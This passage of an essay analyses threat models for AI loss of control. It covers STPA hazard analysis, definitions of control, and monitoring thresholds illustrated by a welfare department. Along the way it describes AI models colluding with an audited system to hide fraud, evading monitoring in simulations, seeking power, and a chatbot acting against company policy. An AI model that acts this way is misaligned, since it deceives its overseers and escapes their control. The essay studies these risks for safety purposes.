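- For weapons, a model has dangerous capabilities, someone releases a biological or other agent, and many people are injured or die.
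- For gradual loss of control, AI systems have general capabilities, AI displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy.

Both paths have three steps, but the one for biological weapons is more informative. Chin adds that someone has to use an AI design tool to help design the agent, then produce it and release it. A government can intervene at any of these stages, for instance by limiting the tool's capabilities or preparing for a pandemic. With gradual loss of control, it is much less clear how people get from losing their jobs to losing their autonomy. In a more detailed diagram, based on an AI-dominated economy, Chin supposes the link is that people can no longer afford basic necessities. A government that paid everyone a generous income would block that path, but not the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, where people depend on a state that no longer needs them.

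Chin admits that the first step is hard to prevent because most people want AI with general capabilities, so most of the work would have to come later. The paper cites the "flash crash" of May 2010 as a precedent. Automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares, which fell and recovered within half an hour. Computerised trading had taken years to spread, so the crash shows a slow change producing a sudden failure. But the market recovered by itself, which makes it a poor precedent for a loss that people can't reverse.

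In the paper's entry for *sudden* loss of control, Chin notes that people who argue for this risk rarely spell out the physical route to extinction, because they mostly want to prevent anyone from building such a system or to make sure it has the right goals. Someone deciding whether to halt development doesn't need to know whether the AI would use drones or a virus. Leaving out the route is reasonable here only because the proposed defences would act before the AI could take it.

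### Hazard analysis without an attacker

Chin recommends a safety engineering method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for risks that involve feedback among many actors. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STPA and the theory behind it to both sudden and gradual loss of control in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

An analyst using STPA draws a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and who reports back. She then asks what would happen if each instruction were missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon, and what could cause this, without needing to assume that anyone in the diagram is hostile.

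Christiano's police department is a simple example. The chief sets targets, software sorts complaints from the public, officers act on what the software passes on, and the chief reads monthly figures that the software compiles. A diagram of this arrangement shows that everything the chief learns about complaints goes through the software. If it drops some of them, the officers don't respond and the chief can't tell. The remedy is a report that reaches her by another route, such as a survey run by somebody else. Richard Ngo had asked why a survey wouldn't expose the failures, and a city could use the diagram to act on his question.

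The analyst needs to know what kind of department is involved and who reports to whom, which most of the gradual stories leave out. She doesn't need a date, a brand of software or a prediction about AI progress.

### What exactly do people lose?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writers on the subject never define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and someone who wins the lottery without cheating doesn't control the win, because she couldn't do it reliably.

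On this definition, control has four requirements. Take a city council that wants safe streets:

1. It has to be able to set goals and change them. It fails if it can no longer agree on what it wants.
2. It needs a working control loop, which means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, and doing it. It fails if its crime figures are false.
3. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. It fails if fraudsters use AI to submit a million fake complaints.
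4. The people and systems working for it need goals that fit its own. It fails if the police only want better figures.

One paper argues that we always have to ask who is in control, and at what level. In the Robodebt case, the department was achieving its goal of raising debts while recipients couldn't get their debts corrected. Asking only whether people were in control gives no clear answer.

This definition suits the gradual stories much better than the Code's does, because it concerns whether people get what they want, not whether they can switch off a model. It also covers cases where people lose control without any AI gaining it, as when the fake complaints overwhelm the council. And it helps a writer find where the failure lies, which matters because false figures, a shortage of staff and a police force with the wrong aims need different remedies.

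Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control is broad. They say that such loss of control has long existed, and their examples include an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. They also let the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on context. The definition is therefore a good guide to how control fails, but it doesn't distinguish a nuisance from a catastrophe. To show that a failure would be catastrophic, a writer still has to explain why the people affected couldn't recover.

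### What each decision requires

The clinic could justify the spare disk just by knowing what it needed to protect, but choosing most of its defences required knowing how a threat could reach it. Safety work on gradual loss of control also varies in how specific a threat model it needs.

| Decision | Who deploys which system? | Which decisions go wrong? | Why are the errors not corrected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
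| Choosing a research topic | Not needed | The type of failure | Needed in outline |
| Designing a test | The kind of system and the tools it can use | Needed exactly, as behaviour a tester can score | Only the safeguard under test |
| Setting a monitoring threshold | Whose figures to watch | Needed as something measurable | Needed, with an estimate of when reversal becomes too expensive |
| Writing a rule | Needed exactly | Needed exactly | Needed, including why people would obey the rule |

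A researcher doesn't need to know which firms will use AI auditors to study whether those auditors collude with the systems they check. But she does need some reason to think the problem would last, because if companies would notice and fix it within a month, her time is better spent elsewhere. Christiano's 2021 story about sensors gives her such a reason, and Part II of the 2019 account gives a rougher one. The crime figures in Part I don't, because readers can't tell why a survey wouldn't reveal the problem.

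To turn the same idea into a test, she could give an AI auditor a set of false accounts and a message from the audited company's AI proposing that they both keep quiet. She has to decide what counts as collusion, which tools the auditor has, and whether it could reasonably expect to collude undetected. If the auditor reports the fraud in all 500 trials, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it colludes in fewer than 0.6 per cent of such cases. She still doesn't know what it would do if it realised it was being tested.

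Testers have begun to do something similar for loss of control in general. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines tests of particular behaviours, which take few resources to run, into a single score for each of 13 advanced models. The scores correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in long simulations, where they pursued harmful aims while evading monitoring. Risk varied systematically between models in ways that capability alone couldn't explain.

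This is encouraging, but with 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The simpler tests predict behaviour in a simulation, which may not match behaviour in a real company. The simulations involve models that evade monitoring, so they have little bearing on a world in which people hand over control willingly.

**Monitoring.** A threshold is a level at which somebody has agreed to act, so it needs a number. A welfare department, for example, might use software to recommend a decision on each claim. RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux suggested watching how often staff override such recommendations. If the rate falls from 6 per cent to 1, the software may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. The department can find out by having independent reviewers decide a sample of the claims without seeing the recommendations. If the reviewers' decisions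 differ from the software's in 5 per cent of cases, the staff are missing about four errors in five.

From that the department knows it has a problem, but not when the problem will become permanent. To know that, it has to know what would stop it from going back. Suppose it handles 10,000 claims a week and a trained officer can decide 50 by hand. It would need 200 officers to work without the software, or 100 if it were willing to delay half the claims in an emergency. If 30 officers leave every year and a replacement takes a year to train, it should start hiring when it gets down to 130, so that it always has at least 100. The 130 comes entirely from the answer to the third question. The department couldn't get that number from a general warning that institutions will come to depend on AI, though the warning might persuade it to look for one.

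A law has to say whom it applies to and what they must do. If it said only that "people must keep meaningful control of AI", a court couldn't tell who had broken it. A welfare recipient could sue under a more specific rule, such as "a welfare officer must examine the evidence before the department raises a debt", if no officer had done so.

Rule writers also have to ask why people would follow a rule. Australian law already based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but for years the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme ignored this and averaged people's annual income across fortnights. A lawmaker who knew only that averaging was wrong might have banned it, which would have added little to the existing law, while one who also knew that the department had kept its decisions away from the courts would have made it harder to settle cases quietly.

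### Risks that are easy to describe

Demanding detail has a serious disadvantage because some dangers are much easier to describe than others. If safety researchers, funders and regulators work only on dangers with a clear adversary and route, they may neglect larger ones. The gradual stories are about organisations that pursue what they can measure instead of what matters, and people working on safety could make the same mistake.

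There are already some signs of this. Chin included biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control because leading laboratories typically test for them. Chin's entries for all three specify a single agent and a direct chain of causes. DeepMind's paper sets structural risks aside, and most frameworks for loss of control look at individual models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published threat models, reports extensive discussion of AI that seeks power. These may simply be the worst risks, or the ones that laboratories are best placed to reduce. But this evidence doesn't show that anyone has compared them with the gradual risks and found the gradual ones smaller.

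Funding work on dangers without requiring any account of how they would cause harm has problems too. Anybody could invent a danger, and nobody could tell whether the work had made a difference. Vagueness is also sometimes a sign that the idea is incoherent.

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on one of two dangers (all figures are invented). A well-described danger has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the money would halve that, a reduction of 1 percentage point. A vague danger has a 5 per cent chance, but nobody knows where to start, so the same money would cut it by only a tenth, a reduction of half a point. The well-described danger looks like the better choice, but the funder could spend a little on making the vague one more specific before deciding.

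But suppose $1 million of research has a 30 per cent chance of finding out how the vague danger would work, and the other $9 million could then halve it, a gain of 2.5 points. If the research fails, the funder spends the $9 million on the well-described danger and gains 0.9 points. On average this plan gains about 1.4 points, more than either of the other plans. A vague threat model can therefore justify some research into the danger it describes, even when it can't justify a test or a law.

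Regulators can allow for this. The Code requires companies to include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour, and to consider current trends in AI when they identify risks, partly because the scientific evidence is incomplete. The chairs who drafted the chapter also recommended that the EU's AI Office set up a foresight unit, because they thought nobody there had the job of watching the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work.

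Some defences, like the clinic's spare disk, work whichever way the danger arrives. A welfare department that keeps enough trained officers to work without its software has some protection if the software turns out to be biased, if the supplier goes bankrupt, or if people gradually lose control of AI systems as Christiano describes. Its minister doesn't have to know which of these will happen, but she does have to explain to the treasury why she needs 130 officers who could be doing something else. That will be easier if she can describe at least one of these threats in detail.
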